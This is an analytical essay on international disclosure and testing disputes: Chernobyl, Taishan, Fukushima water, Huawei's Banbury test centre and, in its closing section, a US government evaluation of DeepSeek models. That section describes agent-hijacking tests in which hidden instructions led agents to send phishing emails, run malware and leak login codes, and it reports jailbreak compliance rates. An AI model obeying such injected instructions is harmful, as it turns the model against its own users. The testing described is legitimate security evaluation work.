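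Other governments had good reason to complain. Iodine tablets protect the thyroid best when people take them before exposure or soon after it, and farmers needed to know whether to keep their cows indoors. Moscow gave no warning even to Poland, its ally, which began giving iodine to children on 29 April after its own instruments had detected the contamination. President Reagan said in a radio address on 4 May that the Soviet Union owed the world an explanation. Some of the accusations went too far. Moscow's silence had left journalists with little except rumour, and in the first days an American news agency reported 2,000 deaths. Two people had died on the night of the explosion, and radiation sickness killed another 28 plant workers and firefighters over the following months.

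Both sides connected the accident to the arms race. American critics of arms control argued that a government that hid a burning reactor could not be trusted to report honestly on its missiles. Mikhail Gorbachev did not speak about the accident on television until 14 May, when he accused Western governments and newspapers of spreading lies. He also presented the disaster as an argument for ending nuclear tests and extended the Soviet Union's own pause in testing until August.

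The European Community also used the accident to justify trade restrictions. On 12 May it suspended imports of fresh food from the Soviet Union, five other Eastern bloc countries and Yugoslavia. It exempted East Germany, whose trade with West Germany had a special status, so politics had some influence on the list. On 30 May the Community replaced the ban with a limit on radioactive caesium in food from any outside country, 370 becquerels per kilogram for milk and baby food and 600 for everything else. (A becquerel is one radioactive decay per second.) Exporters in the banned countries could then sell food that met the limit.

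The Soviet Union made its fullest disclosure at the Vienna headquarters of the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which sets nuclear safety standards and checks that states do not divert civilian material to weapons. From 25 to 29 August, several hundred experts heard a Soviet delegation led by the chemist Valery Legasov, who spoke for about five hours. He described how operators running a test had switched off safety systems, let the power fall too far and withdrawn almost all the control rods. He also admitted that the reactor became more reactive as its cooling water boiled. The detail impressed the Western experts, who had expected evasion.

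The Soviet account was franker about the operators' mistakes than the designers'. Legasov's delegation left out a flaw in the control rods, which could briefly raise the power when operators inserted them to shut the reactor down. Soviet specialists had noticed the effect at another power station in 1983, and Moscow still had more than a dozen reactors of the same type. An IAEA advisory group largely accepted the Soviet version in 1986, then revised its judgement in 1992, after Soviet investigators had published more about the design. Much as with the Sverdlovsk anthrax outbreak, Moscow had shared information with foreign scientists while withholding the most damaging part.

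Work on a treaty was already under way. The leaders of the seven big Western economies had called for a reporting agreement at their Tokyo summit on 5 May, and Gorbachev proposed one in his television speech. The IAEA had published voluntary guidelines on the subject in 1985, which gave the experts who met in Vienna that summer a starting point. The agency's members adopted the Convention on Early Notification of a Nuclear Accident on 26 September 1986, exactly five months after the explosion, together with a companion treaty on emergency assistance. The notification convention came into force a month later.

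The Centre for International Law's *1986 Convention on Early Notification of a Nuclear Accident* (1986) reproduces the text, which is short. The duty applies when an accident at a civilian or military reactor, a fuel plant, a waste store or a similar facility releases radioactive material, or probably will, and the release has crossed or may cross a border in a quantity that could matter for another state's safety. The state responsible must then do three things:

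- notify the states at risk and the IAEA "forthwith" of the accident, its nature, time and place;
- promptly send whatever data it has on the cause, the size and make-up of the release, the weather and the measures it is taking;
- keep updating that information, and answer requests from affected states as far as it reasonably can.

The IAEA forwards the notification to other governments, and every member keeps a contact point open around the clock. A state may send its data in confidence, which restricts how the recipients can use them.

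The convention's obligations are modest. It has no deadline in hours, no inspectors and no penalties, and a state can opt out of binding settlement of disputes when it joins. The state that had the accident is also the first to judge whether the release could matter abroad. The list of facilities the convention covers leaves out nuclear weapons, so a government decides for itself whether to report an accident with a warhead. A government can still stay silent about an accident, although its neighbours may well detect the release. In the autumn of 2017 monitoring stations across Europe detected a cloud of radioactive ruthenium. European scientists traced it to the southern Urals, where Russia reprocesses nuclear fuel at a complex called Mayak, but Russia denied responsibility and no state has ever reported an accident that would explain the cloud.

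The companies that run nuclear plants made a separate arrangement. After Three Mile Island, American operators had set up an institute to inspect one another's plants. Chernobyl persuaded operators elsewhere that a bad accident anywhere would damage all of them, and in May 1989, near the end of the Cold War, they founded the World Association of Nuclear Operators (WANO) in Moscow. Every company that runs a commercial nuclear power station now belongs to it.

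WANO's main tool is the peer review. A team of experienced staff from other operators spends two or three weeks at a plant, watching people work, interviewing them, and comparing what they do with best practice elsewhere. The team gives its findings to the plant's managers, and WANO does not publish them. Members also send each other reports of faults and near misses. Confidentiality gives managers a reason to show reviewers their problems, because newspapers, competitors and foreign ministries won't read the findings. This is why the arrangement interests people who study AI labs. But confidentiality also means that outsiders have to rely on WANO's own account of how well the reviews work. Tokyo Electric Power Company (TEPCO) was a member when a tsunami wrecked its Fukushima Daiichi plant in March 2011. WANO's reviews had concentrated on day-to-day operation, and it extended them to emergency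 planning and aspects of plant design only after the accident.

The four questions have fairly clear answers for Chernobyl. The charge of concealment was true, although some of the numbers attached to it were not. Western leaders and Gorbachev each recast the accident for their own publics and for the arms talks. The measures that followed were a brief food ban, a caesium limit and a treaty. The Soviet government disclosed the accident late and under pressure. It then told foreign specialists much more than it told its own people, from whom it kept much of the health data secret for several years.

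### Taishan and the wording of a waiver

On 14 June 2021 CNN reported that the US government had spent a week assessing a possible leak at the Taishan nuclear power plant in Guangdong, southern China. The warning had come from Framatome, the French company that designed the plant's two reactors and whose main owner is the French utility EDF. EDF held 30% of the joint venture that ran the plant, and the state-owned China General Nuclear (CGN) and a Guangdong utility held the rest. According to Cohen's *Concerns over possible leak at nuclear plant in southern China*, Framatome had warned the US Department of Energy of an "imminent radiological threat" to the site and the public. Framatome also accused the Chinese regulator of raising safety limits to keep the reactor running.

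The French company Framatome wrote to Washington about a reactor in China because it wanted to send its Chinese partner technical information of American origin. It needed American permission to do so, the consultant Jeremy Gordon explained in the trade magazine Nuclear Engineering International. The magazine found the letter strange, since no American plant used the design.

Permission had become very hard to get. The U.S. Department of Energy's *U.S. Policy Framework on Civil Nuclear Cooperation with China*, issued in October 2018, set a presumption of approval for technology that would help other Chinese operators run their reactors safely, but a presumption of denial for any transfer to CGN, which was under indictment in the United States. In August 2019 the Commerce Department added CGN to its Entity List, a register of foreign organisations that need a licence to receive American goods.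 It said in the Federal Register (2019) that it did so because CGN had engaged in or enabled efforts to acquire advanced American nuclear technology for military uses.

Two exceptions remained, both set out in eCFR's *Generally authorized activities*, the online text of the federal rule. A company may give safety assistance to a foreign civilian reactor if the Department of Energy approves in writing within 45 days. It may also act to prevent or correct a current or imminent radiological emergency that seriously endangers people outside the plant. For this it needs only to notify the department and wait 48 hours for an objection, provided the department sees no other way of dealing with the emergency.

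On 3 June Framatome filed what CNN called an operational safety assistance request, and on 8 June it asked for a faster decision, citing an imminent threat. Someone then showed the memo to CNN, whose readers had no reason to know that the phrase closely followed the wording of a licensing rule. Gordon argues that this wording, together with a build-up of gas and a change in the limits, produced an international scare. His reading is persuasive, although Framatome never publicly explained its choice of words and may have been seriously worried, since a company has little commercial reason to spread alarm about a reactor it designed.

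The technical problem was real but small. Reactor fuel sits in thin sealed tubes called rods, and when a tube cracks, gases such as krypton and xenon escape into the water that circulates through the core. This water stays in a closed circuit inside the containment building. On 16 June China's National Nuclear Safety Administration said that about five of the reactor's rods were probably damaged. In World Nuclear News' *Fuel failure confirmed at Taishan 1*, the regulator said the designers had allowed for damage to 0.25% of the rods, which is about 160 of the 63,865 in the core.

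The regulator also called the damage a common phenomenon, which somewhat understated the problem. The same article cites an IAEA average of about 14 leaks per million rods loaded. At that rate, a core of this size would have about one leaking rod, so Taishan had roughly five times the usual number.

The accusation about limits was partly right. The regulator denied raising the radiation limit outside the plant, but S&P Global (2021) reported that it had approved a higher limit for gases in the reactor's cooling water. Framatome had said that a limit protecting people off site had more than doubled. The two may well be the same limit, because regulators set limits on cooling water partly by calculating the dose that neighbours would receive if a pipe broke. Framatome had also told the Energy Department that the reactor had reached 90% of the new limit by 30 May.

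CNN also misidentified the Chinese regulator as the "National Nuclear Security Administration", an American agency with the same initials, and described it as a body concerned with the military uses of nuclear science. Readers could easily have concluded that China's weapons establishment was setting the safety limits at a civilian power station.

China was slow to answer in full. CGN announced on 13 June, the day before CNN's story appeared, that the plant was operating normally. The regulator's fuller explanation came 44 hours after the story, by Gordon's count, and he contrasts this with operators elsewhere, who train to make a first public statement within an hour. China also reported the damaged rods to the IAEA, which published China's assurance that no radiation had escaped (IAEA, 2021). The 1986 Early Notification Convention probably did not require that report, since nothing suggested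 a release that could matter in another country. American officials told CNN that treaties would have obliged them to announce any risk to the Chinese public. The 1986 convention, at least, puts the duty to notify on the state responsible for the plant, which was China.

The story added to several existing disputes. Opponents of nuclear power in France used it against plans for more reactors of the same design, and critics in Britain used it against CGN's 20% share in a planned plant at Sizewell. The British government bought CGN out of Sizewell in 2022, but because of wider worries about Chinese ownership. Williams, in *How Taishan almost became China's Chernobyl*, compared the episode with Kiev's May Day parade of 1986, which Soviet leaders allowed to go ahead while the Chernobyl reactor was still burning. However, the Chernobyl explosion had contaminated much of Europe, whereas the gas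 at Taishan had remained inside the plant.

The US National Security Council held several meetings about the warning, but officials concluded that the plant was not at a crisis level, and no new sanctions followed. A disagreement between the reactor's owners led to its shutdown. EDF (2021) announced on 22 July that the readings were below the limits in force at Taishan, which it considered consistent with international practice, but that under its own procedures it would have shut down such a reactor in France. Eight days later CGN took the reactor offline to find the cause and replace the damaged fuel, though it maintained that the reactor could have kept running (World Nuclear News, *CGN takes Taishan 1 offline following fuel failure*).

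The fault at Taishan was real, but the sanctions gave Framatome an incentive to describe a maintenance problem as an emergency. They also brought American security officials into a matter that engineers might otherwise have discussed only among themselves. Framatome softened its language as soon as the story broke and said that the plant was "operating within the safety parameters". The next company in its position may avoid the publicity by managing without American help, which would make the reactor less safe.

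### Fukushima and the ban on Japanese fish

The dispute over Fukushima concerns a water release that Japan announced more than two years in advance. Water has been collecting at the wrecked plant since 2011, partly because TEPCO has to cool the melted fuel. A filtering system called ALPS removes most of the radioactive material except tritium, a radioactive form of hydrogen that becomes part of the water itself. World Nuclear News' *Fukushima water release is safe, IAEA concludes* put the capacity of the storage tanks at 1.37 million cubic metres, and TEPCO expected them to be full by early 2024. In April 2021 the Japanese government decided to dilute the water and pump it into the sea over several decades.

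Japan asked the IAEA to review the plan, and the agency set up a task force with outside experts from eleven countries, including China, Russia and South Korea. In July 2023 the agency concluded that the plan was consistent with international safety standards and would have a "negligible radiological impact" on people and the environment. The finding was narrower than Japan's supporters sometimes implied. Japan had already decided to release the water into the sea when it requested the review, so the agency did not compare that choice with alternatives such as longer storage. Its director-general wrote that the report was not an endorsement of the policy. Liu Senlin, the task force's Chinese expert, told a Chinese state newspaper that the agency had been hasty and had treated the experts' opinions only as reference material.

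TEPCO began releasing the Fukushima water on 24 August 2023. China banned all Japanese seafood the same day, citing consumer safety, and Russia joined the ban that October. China had been the largest buyer of Japanese seafood, so the ban mainly hurt people such as Hokkaido's scallop farmers, who had nothing to do with the plant. Chinese boats kept fishing in the north-west Pacific. The ban is hard to explain as a health measure because it depended on the seller's nationality rather than on where the fish were caught or what they contained.

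Japan replied by pointing to tritium from China's own power stations, which reactors everywhere produce and release. The figures below are annual releases to water, in trillions of becquerels (TBq). Most come from the Embassy of Japan in China's *Information on tritium*. The Hongyanhe figure comes from Japanese officials, as reported by a Tokyo newspaper and relayed by AsiaNews (2023). The Qinshan figure comes from China's nuclear energy yearbook, as reported on Nordot, a Japanese news platform.

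| Site | Year | Tritium released to water (TBq) |
|---|---|---|
| Fukushima Daiichi before the accident | 2010 | 2.2 |
| Fukushima treated water | yearly limit | 22 |
| Sanmen, China | 2020 | 20 |
| Fuqing, China | 2020 | 52 |
| Sendai, Japan | 2020 | 55 |
| Hongyanhe, China | 2021 | 90 |
| Qinshan, China | 2022 | 202 |
| Heysham B, Britain | 2019 | 396 |
| Sellafield reprocessing plant, Britain | 2019 | 423 |
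| Bruce, Canada | 2018 | 756 |

By the embassy's conversion, the yearly limit of 22 TBq equals about 0.4 grams of pure tritiated water. According to the Chinese yearbook, releases at 15 of the 19 monitoring points at Chinese nuclear plants exceeded that amount in 2022. Some of the variation in releases between plants comes from size and design. Bruce has eight reactors, and all of them use heavy water, which produces far more tritium than ordinary water. Two of the reactors at Qinshan also use heavy water.

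Japanese officials also chose comparisons that favored Japan. Japan's Ministry of the Environment (2022) noted that the limit equals the plant's operating target before the accident, but the plant had been releasing only a tenth of that target. The chief cabinet secretary called the limit far stricter than those of China and South Korea, but it applies only to the Fukushima water, and the Sendai plant in southern Japan released two and a half times as much in 2020 as the limit allows.

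China's foreign ministry rejected the comparison. Its spokesman said that the Fukushima water could not be compared with discharge from plants in normal operation, The Japan Times (2023) reported. Chinese officials quoted in Asia News Network's *Japanese claim on Chinese nuclear plant waste dismissed* (2023) said the two differed in essence. The objection has some merit, because water that has touched melted fuel picks up strontium, caesium and other substances more dangerous than tritium, and the comparison ignores them. TEPCO also weakened its own case in 2018. After years in which the public had heard mainly about tritium, it acknowledged that more than four-fifths of the treated water in its tanks still exceeded the legal limits for other substances.

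But the origin of the water matters less than what is left in it when it reaches the sea. TEPCO has promised to refilter the water until it meets those limits, and the IAEA compared TEPCO's measurements with those of other laboratories and found them accurate. Xinhua's *Japan's cumulative release of Fukushima nuclear-contaminated wastewater tops 190,000 tonnes* (2026) reports that in the 25th round of pumping, which ended on 13 November 2026, TEPCO discharged 7,835 tonnes of water containing about 1.4 TBq of tritium. That is nearly 180,000 becquerels per litre before dilution, so TEPCO must dilute the water about 120-fold to stay under its ceiling of 1,500. China's state news agency uses "nuclear-contaminated wastewater" throughout, while Japan insists on "treated water", so the term a text uses shows which side it is on.

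For a time Beijing treated its objection as something Japan could resolve through negotiation. In September 2024 the two governments announced an understanding that Chinese scientists would join an expanded IAEA monitoring programme and take their own samples, and that China would gradually resume imports. The scientists found nothing abnormal. On 29 June 2025 China's customs agency allowed imports of seafood again from 37 of Japan's 47 prefectures, but not from Fukushima and nine others whose food it had restricted since the 2011 accident. The first scallop shipment left Hokkaido in early November.

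On 7 November 2025 Japan's new prime minister, Sanae Takaichi, told parliament that a Chinese naval blockade of Taiwan could count as a threat to Japan's survival. In securitization theory this was itself a securitizing move, since under Japanese law such a threat can allow the use of force that is otherwise forbidden. On 19 November Beijing again suspended imports of Japanese seafood. A foreign ministry spokeswoman said that Japan had failed to supply promised technical documents, and that after Takaichi's remarks its seafood would find no market in China anyway. *Few signs of thaw in Japan-China relations* (Johnson and Yoshida, 2026) lists the renewed ban with restrictions on rare-earth exports and warnings to tourists as parts of a crackdown that Beijing has ostensibly linked to Japanese "remilitarization".

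Nothing known about the water had changed in those twelve days. Two months earlier, laboratories from six countries, including China, had received samples of seawater and flounder from near the plant. 日本時事新聞's *処理水放出後の海水と魚、6か国とIAEAの分析値がほぼ一致 ロシアの1機関はトリチウムで外れ値* (2026), a Japanese news report, describes close agreement between the ten participating institutions, apart from one Russian laboratory's tritium reading. The comparison shows that the measurements are reliable, but the judgement that the levels are harmless rests on the IAEA's wider assessment. Still, Beijing can no longer say that it has to rely on Japanese numbers. When Takaichi made her first visit to China as prime minister in November 2026, Japan Today's *Frosty China welcome likely for Japan PM due to Taiwan row* (2026) forecast a brief handshake with Xi Jinping and no formal meeting.

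Japan and China both still publish their data. TEPCO announces the volume and tritium content of each discharge, and the IAEA keeps staff at the plant. The Chinese yearbook with the 2022 figures became news in Japan after Japanese officials had already used the 2021 figures against Beijing. So far, disclosure has hurt exporters more than the institutions that disclose.

### Why one dispute produced a rule

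Chernobyl led to a treaty partly because any government could imagine itself on either side of the next accident. The fallout had reached both Soviet allies and Western countries, and most of the states that wanted a warning also ran reactors that might one day oblige them to give one. The Soviet government wanted the treaty too, so signing it did not look like giving in. A state could also join without opening its plants, admitting a fault or accepting outside judgments of its reactor designs. These light requirements may make the treaty a more realistic model than inspections for the AI incident channel that Washington and Beijing are planning.

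Relations between the powers mattered in 1986 as well. Gorbachev wanted agreements with the West, and a Soviet leader with other plans might have refused. Chernobyl and Fukushima both had technical and political sides, and they differed more in what the other side lacked. In 1986 governments lacked information, which a duty to report could supply. In 2023 China had an expert on the task force, the IAEA's assessment and two years' notice, and by 2025 it had its own samples, so another reporting rule would have given it nothing it needed.

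China's ban also had no fixed condition for ending. The European Community's 1986 caesium limit gave exporters a threshold to meet, and customs officers could apply it regardless of relations with Moscow. Beijing never published a level of radioactivity below which it would have to accept Japanese fish, so it could lift the ban when relations improved and restore it when they worsened, without having to argue that the water's radioactivity had changed.

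## Huawei's British test centre

From 2010 Huawei, the Chinese telecoms equipment maker, paid for a centre in Banbury, Oxfordshire, where staff with British security clearance searched its products for flaws. A board led by a senior British intelligence official, set up in 2014, oversaw the work and published a report on it every year from 2015. These terms were harder than those for nuclear operators, who let colleagues from other companies inspect their plants on the understanding that nobody will publish the findings. An AI company that let testers from a wary foreign government examine its models would be in much the same position as Huawei.

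### A centre that Huawei paid for

Huawei's equipment was in the British network before the testing began. In 2005 BT, the former state telephone monopoly, contracted to buy routers and other equipment from Huawei for a national upgrade. BT had told officials of Huawei's interest, but they did not tell ministers, according to Out-Law, a legal news service.

The Huawei Cyber Security Evaluation Centre (HCSEC) opened in November 2010 under an agreement between the company and the government. Parliament's Intelligence and Security Committee, which oversees the intelligence agencies, believed that the government had used Huawei's worries about its reputation to get the centre. Ministers replied in the *Government Response to the Intelligence and Security Committee's Report of Session 2013-14* (2013) that the centre had become necessary only as Huawei won more British contracts. Both accounts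 could be true, since Huawei wanted British business and was losing business elsewhere. By 2013 a committee of the US House of Representatives had concluded that equipment from Huawei and ZTE, another Chinese firm, "could undermine core US national-security interests", and Australia had shut Huawei out of its national broadband network, Mobile World Live reported.

Huawei funded the whole centre, which was only approaching full operation in 2013, according to ISPreview's *UK Intelligence Committee Raises Security Fears over BT and Chinese Kit* (2013). The parliamentary committee criticised it as a "self-policing arrangement" and wanted GCHQ, the signals intelligence agency, to employ the testers (Information Age's *MPs unconvinced by Huawei's cyber security unit, "the Cell"*). After a review by the National Security Adviser, the government instead gave GCHQ the leading role in appointing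 the centre's senior staff, and early in 2014 it set up an oversight board.

GCHQ's head of cyber security, Ciaran Martin, chaired the board. The Register's *Huawei networking kit gets the green light from Blighty's spooks* (2015) lists a senior Huawei executive, Ryan Ding, as his deputy, alongside members from government departments, BT and Vodafone. The board worked by consensus, though GCHQ had the final say. It agreed its reports unanimously, so Huawei's representative endorsed the findings that later hurt the company.

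### How the testing worked

Every tester needed the same level of vetting as British intelligence officers. Vetting usually took six months, during which new recruits worked under escort. Three recruits failed it in 2017 and had to leave. The centre had 38 staff at the end of 2018. Because Huawei paid their salaries, the accountants Ernst & Young checked each year, at the British government's expense, whether Huawei's headquarters could influence the centre's budget, hiring, choice of products or reports. They never found a serious problem. The National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), a part of GCHQ that Martin went on to lead, judged the quality of the technical work.

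The NCSC, the network operators and the centre drew up the year's programme together, and the NCSC approved it. Some evaluations covered a single product, while others examined an operator's whole set-up, with several Huawei products working together on a copy of its network that the testers had built in Banbury. The NCSC wanted every relevant product tested at least once every two years.

When testers found a flaw, they told the NCSC, the affected operators and Huawei at the same time. They could delay giving Huawei the full details if the flaw was serious enough to matter nationally, and they did so once in 2019. The NCSC is part of GCHQ, which also spies on foreign networks, and for a while it knew more about the flaw than Huawei did, a risk that any company has to accept if it lets a government test its products.

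The hardest part of the job was establishing that the source code the testers read matched the software British networks ran. Programmers write source code, which people can read, and a tool called a compiler turns it into a binary, the file of machine instructions that the equipment runs. Huawei compiled its binaries in China, so the centre had to compile the source code itself and check that the result was equivalent to the binary Huawei shipped.

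For years Huawei's own engineers could not reliably produce the same binary twice. Their build machines held leftovers from earlier jobs, and some of their compilers gave different results from the same input. In 2018 the board reported that one of four pilot products had a repeatable build. A year later it said that no British operator could install that version, because it depended on software that their networks did not have.

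### Limited assurance

In 2017, the HCSEC Oversight Board still concluded in *Huawei cyber security evaluation centre* (2017) that the centre had given assurance that any risks to national security had "been sufficiently mitigated". In July 2018, in its *Huawei Cyber Security Evaluation Centre (HCSEC) Oversight Board Annual Report 2018* (2018), the board said it could provide "only limited assurance" of this. That was mainly because nobody could yet trace the code that testers read to the software in the networks, and because some products relied on another company's software whose support would run out in 2020, before the products were due to retire.

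The board's criticism was much sharper in March 2019, when it described "serious and systematic defects in Huawei's software engineering and cyber security competence" in its *Annual Report 2019*. The centre had reported several hundred vulnerabilities and other problems to operators in 2018, including default passwords and weak encryption. It had also compared two versions of the software for a 4G base station, the newer of which was supposed to include Huawei's improvements. The older version contained 70 complete copies of OpenSSL, a common encryption library, in four different releases. The newer version had only six copies, but it still appeared to include code with ten publicly known flaws, some dating from 2006.

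Another example concerned functions that copy data in memory. Huawei's own rules required safe versions, which check that the data will fit, but about 11% of the direct calls to one family of these functions used unsafe versions. Some of the source code redefined a function with "safe" in its name so that it called an unsafe one, and the board thought that some developers "may be actively working to hide bad coding practice". Huawei promised to spend 2 billion dollars over five years on reforming its engineering. The board called this a proposed budget for activities that Huawei had not yet specified.

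In the 2019 report, the NCSC also said it did not believe the defects were "a result of Chinese state interference". The centre had found carelessness rather than a back door, which is a hidden way in that somebody has put there on purpose. The difference matters for judging Huawei's honesty, but it matters less for the safety of a network, because a hostile state that discovers an accidental flaw can use it just as well. The NCSC's judgement covered only the defects that had been found. So few binaries had been matched to their source code that the centre could not rule out a back door in the rest.

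The reports show that Huawei fell short of the good practice the NCSC expected. They cannot show that its products were worse than those of Ericsson and Nokia, its main competitors in Britain, because neither company had an equivalent centre.

The table gives the verdicts from 2018 onwards, including those in the board's *Annual Report 2020* (2020) and *Annual Report 2021* (2021). Each report covers work done in the previous calendar year.

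| Report | Product evaluations | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| 2018 | 27 | "Only limited assurance" |
| 2019 | 39 | "Only limited assurance"; no material progress on the 2018 problems |
| 2020 | 42 | "Only limited assurance"; limited progress |
| 2021 | 24 | Sustained progress on individual faults, but "no overall improvement" in quality |

### From the findings to the ban

The American case against Huawei predated these reports and rested on what Beijing could order a Chinese company to do, a concern that perfect code would not have resolved. Australia made a similar argument in August 2018, when it barred from its 5G networks suppliers that might have to obey a foreign government. The British findings were still useful to Huawei's opponents. The American law firm Skadden (2019) wrote that the 2019 report "bolsters, with significant technical detail" the concerns of US officials, although the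 firm also noted the finding about state interference. Evidence of bad engineering was thus used to support a suspicion of espionage, although it had little bearing on whether Huawei was spying.

British ministers had read both reports when they decided in January 2020 to let Huawei stay. They kept it out of the sensitive core of the 5G network and capped its share of the access network, which connects phones to masts, at 35%. The NCSC advised operators to use a "high risk vendor" only if that vendor had a special scheme for managing the danger. Only Huawei had such a scheme, and the Banbury centre was its main part. The NCSC had argued in 2019 that even limited assurance was possible only because the centre's work had made the defects fairly well understood. Many Conservative MPs disagreed with the policy, and 38 of them voted in March to force Huawei out.

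On 15 May 2020 the US Commerce Department tightened its sanctions on Huawei. It had put the company on the Entity List a year earlier, but the listing generally covered foreign-made goods only if more than a quarter of their content was American. Huawei had stockpiled parts and replaced American chips with its own designs. The new rule required a licence to supply Huawei with chips it had helped to design if the factory, in any country, used certain American technology. Almost every suitable factory did.

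The NCSC wrote in a published summary that Huawei could either fit general-purpose chips into products designed for its own, or try to build chips without American tools, which would normally take decades. It thought the testers would face unfamiliar equipment made in a hurry either way. The rule also prevented the testing itself, because the centre was legally part of Huawei's British company, which was on the Entity List too, so Huawei could no longer send it the affected equipment, designs or binaries.

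On 14 July the government banned operators from buying new Huawei 5G equipment after the end of the year and told them to remove all Huawei equipment from their 5G networks by the end of 2027. The UK Government's announcement, *Huawei to be removed from UK 5G networks by 2027*, gives "new US sanctions" as the reason. The oversight board later said it had no input into the decision.

Because of the sanctions, Huawei would have to redesign its products, and the centre's test reports were part of the reason Britain did not trust it to do so. The NCSC wrote that "Huawei's historical software engineering does not give us confidence" that the company could fit new chips safely, and expected the known quality problems to get worse.

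The official reason, American sanctions, explains the ban on new purchases better than the removal of existing equipment. The NCSC was willing to go on managing 5G equipment made before the rule. The closest it came to arguing for removal was a worry that later sanctions might stop Huawei from maintaining that equipment. Political pressure probably accounts for part of the decision to remove it. Meyer (2020), in *The U.K. is finally banning Huawei's 5G equipment*, wrote that the government had given in to Washington and to its own MPs, and Segal, of the Council on Foreign Relations, began his comment with "Score one for the Trump administration." This doesn't contradict the official account, since the sanctions were themselves a form of American pressure.

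In October 2022 ministers issued directions that legally required 35 telecoms companies to carry out the removal. The UK Government's separate *Designation Notice under section 105Z8 of the Communications Act 2003* cites the board's reports from 2018 to 2021 as one reason for treating Huawei as a security risk, along with Chinese cyber-attacks, Chinese law, the sanctions and Britain's growing dependence on the company. An earlier draft had described the quality of Huawei's products as "low" and its processes as "opaque", even though the company had handed over its source code. The final notice uses neither word.

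Huawei objected that it faced more scrutiny than other suppliers and that the government could not show its products were any worse. In the UK Government's *Proposals to issue a designation notice and designated vendor direction for Huawei* (2022), ministers responded by citing the same reports again and gave no test results for other suppliers' equipment. Huawei was right that the comparison was missing. But the notice rests on several risks combined, and an equally buggy product from a Swedish or Finnish supplier would not carry the risk posed by Chinese intelligence law.

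### What openness cost Huawei and what it gained

Huawei's openness supplied part of the case against it. Outsiders could not have examined its source code unless Huawei provided it, whereas American officials can test Chinese open-weight AI models without the developer's help. No other government had published such detailed criticism of Huawei, and that criticism appeared in the NCSC's reasoning in 2020 and in the legal notice of 2022. The record does not show that the findings caused the ban. Ministers had known about them for well over a year when they decided to keep Huawei, and the United States and Australia turned against the company without a test centre.

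The Banbury centre is more likely to have helped Huawei keep and extend its position in Britain over a decade than to have won it that position. BT signed its contract with Huawei five years before the centre opened, and Huawei sold a great deal of equipment in other European countries that had no comparable centre. By July 2019 Huawei held an estimated 44% of Britain's full-fibre market and 35% of its mobile access market. ZTE, which had no test centre, offers a rough comparison. In April 2018 the NCSC warned British operators against using ZTE's equipment because the NCSC could not manage the risk. But its reasoning was partly that Huawei was already in Britain and a second Chinese supplier would undermine the existing safeguards.

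Huawei's clearest benefit from the test centre came in January 2020, when having such a scheme was a condition of staying in the British market. But its place in Britain now depended on testing that a third government could interrupt, and the United States did so without disputing any of the results.

Huawei kept the centre open after the ban and moved the testers into a separate company, Cyber Security Evaluations Limited, so that their work could continue despite the Entity List. The board recorded steady repairs to individual faults during 2020. There were small signs of strain. The centre's yearly letter of authority, which guarantees its independence from headquarters, arrived late. Uncertainty about the new telecoms security law also led to a contractual issue that limited the NCSC's freedom to choose which products to test. The board insisted that the NCSC alone must make that choice,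 and reported that Huawei understood this.

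## Washington's safety case against Chinese AI models

In January 2025 DeepSeek, a company in Hangzhou, published the parameters of its R1 model, so American testers could examine it without an agreement like Britain's with Huawei. That July, President Trump's AI Action Plan directed CAISI to evaluate leading Chinese models and publish its findings. Early in 2026 American AI companies accused Chinese ones of copying their models. By the end of that year officials and members of Congress were citing both the test results and the alleged copying as reasons to restrict Chinese AI.

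### The DeepSeek evaluation

CAISI published its first evaluation on 30 September 2025. *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks*, from its parent agency NIST, explains that testers used 19 public and private benchmarks to compare three DeepSeek models (R1, R1-0528 and V3.1) with OpenAI's GPT-5, GPT-5-mini and gpt-oss and Anthropic's Opus 4. The best American model won on almost every benchmark and solved over 20% more of the software engineering and cyber tasks. CAISI also found DeepSeek more expensive to use, since one American model performed equally well for 35% less on average.

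The figures that politicians quoted came from the security tests. In agent hijacking, an attacker targets a model that acts for its user, for example by reading and sending email. The attacker hides an instruction in something the model will read, such as an incoming message, and the tester counts how often the model obeys it. Agents built on R1-0528, DeepSeek's most secure model, followed such instructions 12 times as often as agents built on leading American models. In the simulation, the DeepSeek agents sent phishing emails, ran malware and gave away login details. The rates vary by task. Ticong (2025), in *DeepSeek AI Models Are Easier to Hack Than US Rivals*, reports that R1 tried to send two-factor login codes in 37% of tests, against 4% for American models. V3.1 sent phishing emails in 48% of attempts and the leading American model in none, according to Daily Security Review's *NIST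 Flags DeepSeek Adoption Over Security, Censorship and Cost Concerns*.

CAISI also tried jailbreaks, which are prompts worded to get a model to answer requests it would normally refuse. With a common jailbreak, R1-0528 complied with 94% of openly malicious requests, compared with 8% for the American models.

The political test used 190 questions about Chinese history, politics and foreign relations. DeepSeek's models repeated four times as many inaccurate or misleading Communist Party narratives as the American models, though the rates were fairly low. According to Ticong, such narratives appeared in 5% of V3.1's English answers and 12% of its Chinese ones, against 2 to 3% for the American models. Chinese rules require public AI services to uphold "core socialist values", so a developer following the law would produce some of these answers. They are a defect for anyone who wants an honest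 answer about Tiananmen Square, but they do not make a computer network less secure.

Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick called CAISI's report an evaluation of "American vs. adversary AI" and said that DeepSeek's weakness "shows why relying on foreign AI is dangerous and shortsighted". CAISI had tested three DeepSeek models, which is little basis for a claim about foreign AI in general. Axios' *AI standards institute sounds alarm over DeepSeek* (2025) quotes Representative Darin LaHood, who hoped the findings would win votes for a bill to ban DeepSeek from government devices, and a consultant who said the situation was "like Huawei on steroids".

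The hijacking results give a firm a good reason to avoid DeepSeek, or to add its own protection, when it builds an email assistant. They are much less relevant to government phones, because a civil servant who uses DeepSeek's app mainly risks sending data to China. CAISI did not test that risk because it ran the models on machines it controlled. *DeepSeek Unmasked*, a report by the House Select Committee on the CCP, accused the service of passing Americans' data through infrastructure connected to a Chinese military company.

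### Objections to the tests

Eric Hartford makes open models without the usual refusals, which gives him an interest in their reputation. He called CAISI's evaluation of DeepSeek a political hit piece. In *The Demonization of DeepSeek*, he argues that CAISI found no back door, blurred the difference between using DeepSeek's service and running its model at home, left out other open models such as Llama, and relied on private benchmarks that nobody else can run.

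Hartford is right about the back door, though CAISI had not claimed to find one. He is partly wrong about the comparison, because gpt-oss is also an open-weight model, and he describes it as "hilariously easy to jailbreak". But with only one American open-weight model for comparison, the results don't show how much of DeepSeek's weakness is common to open models and how much comes from a small budget for safety training, which is Hartford's explanation.

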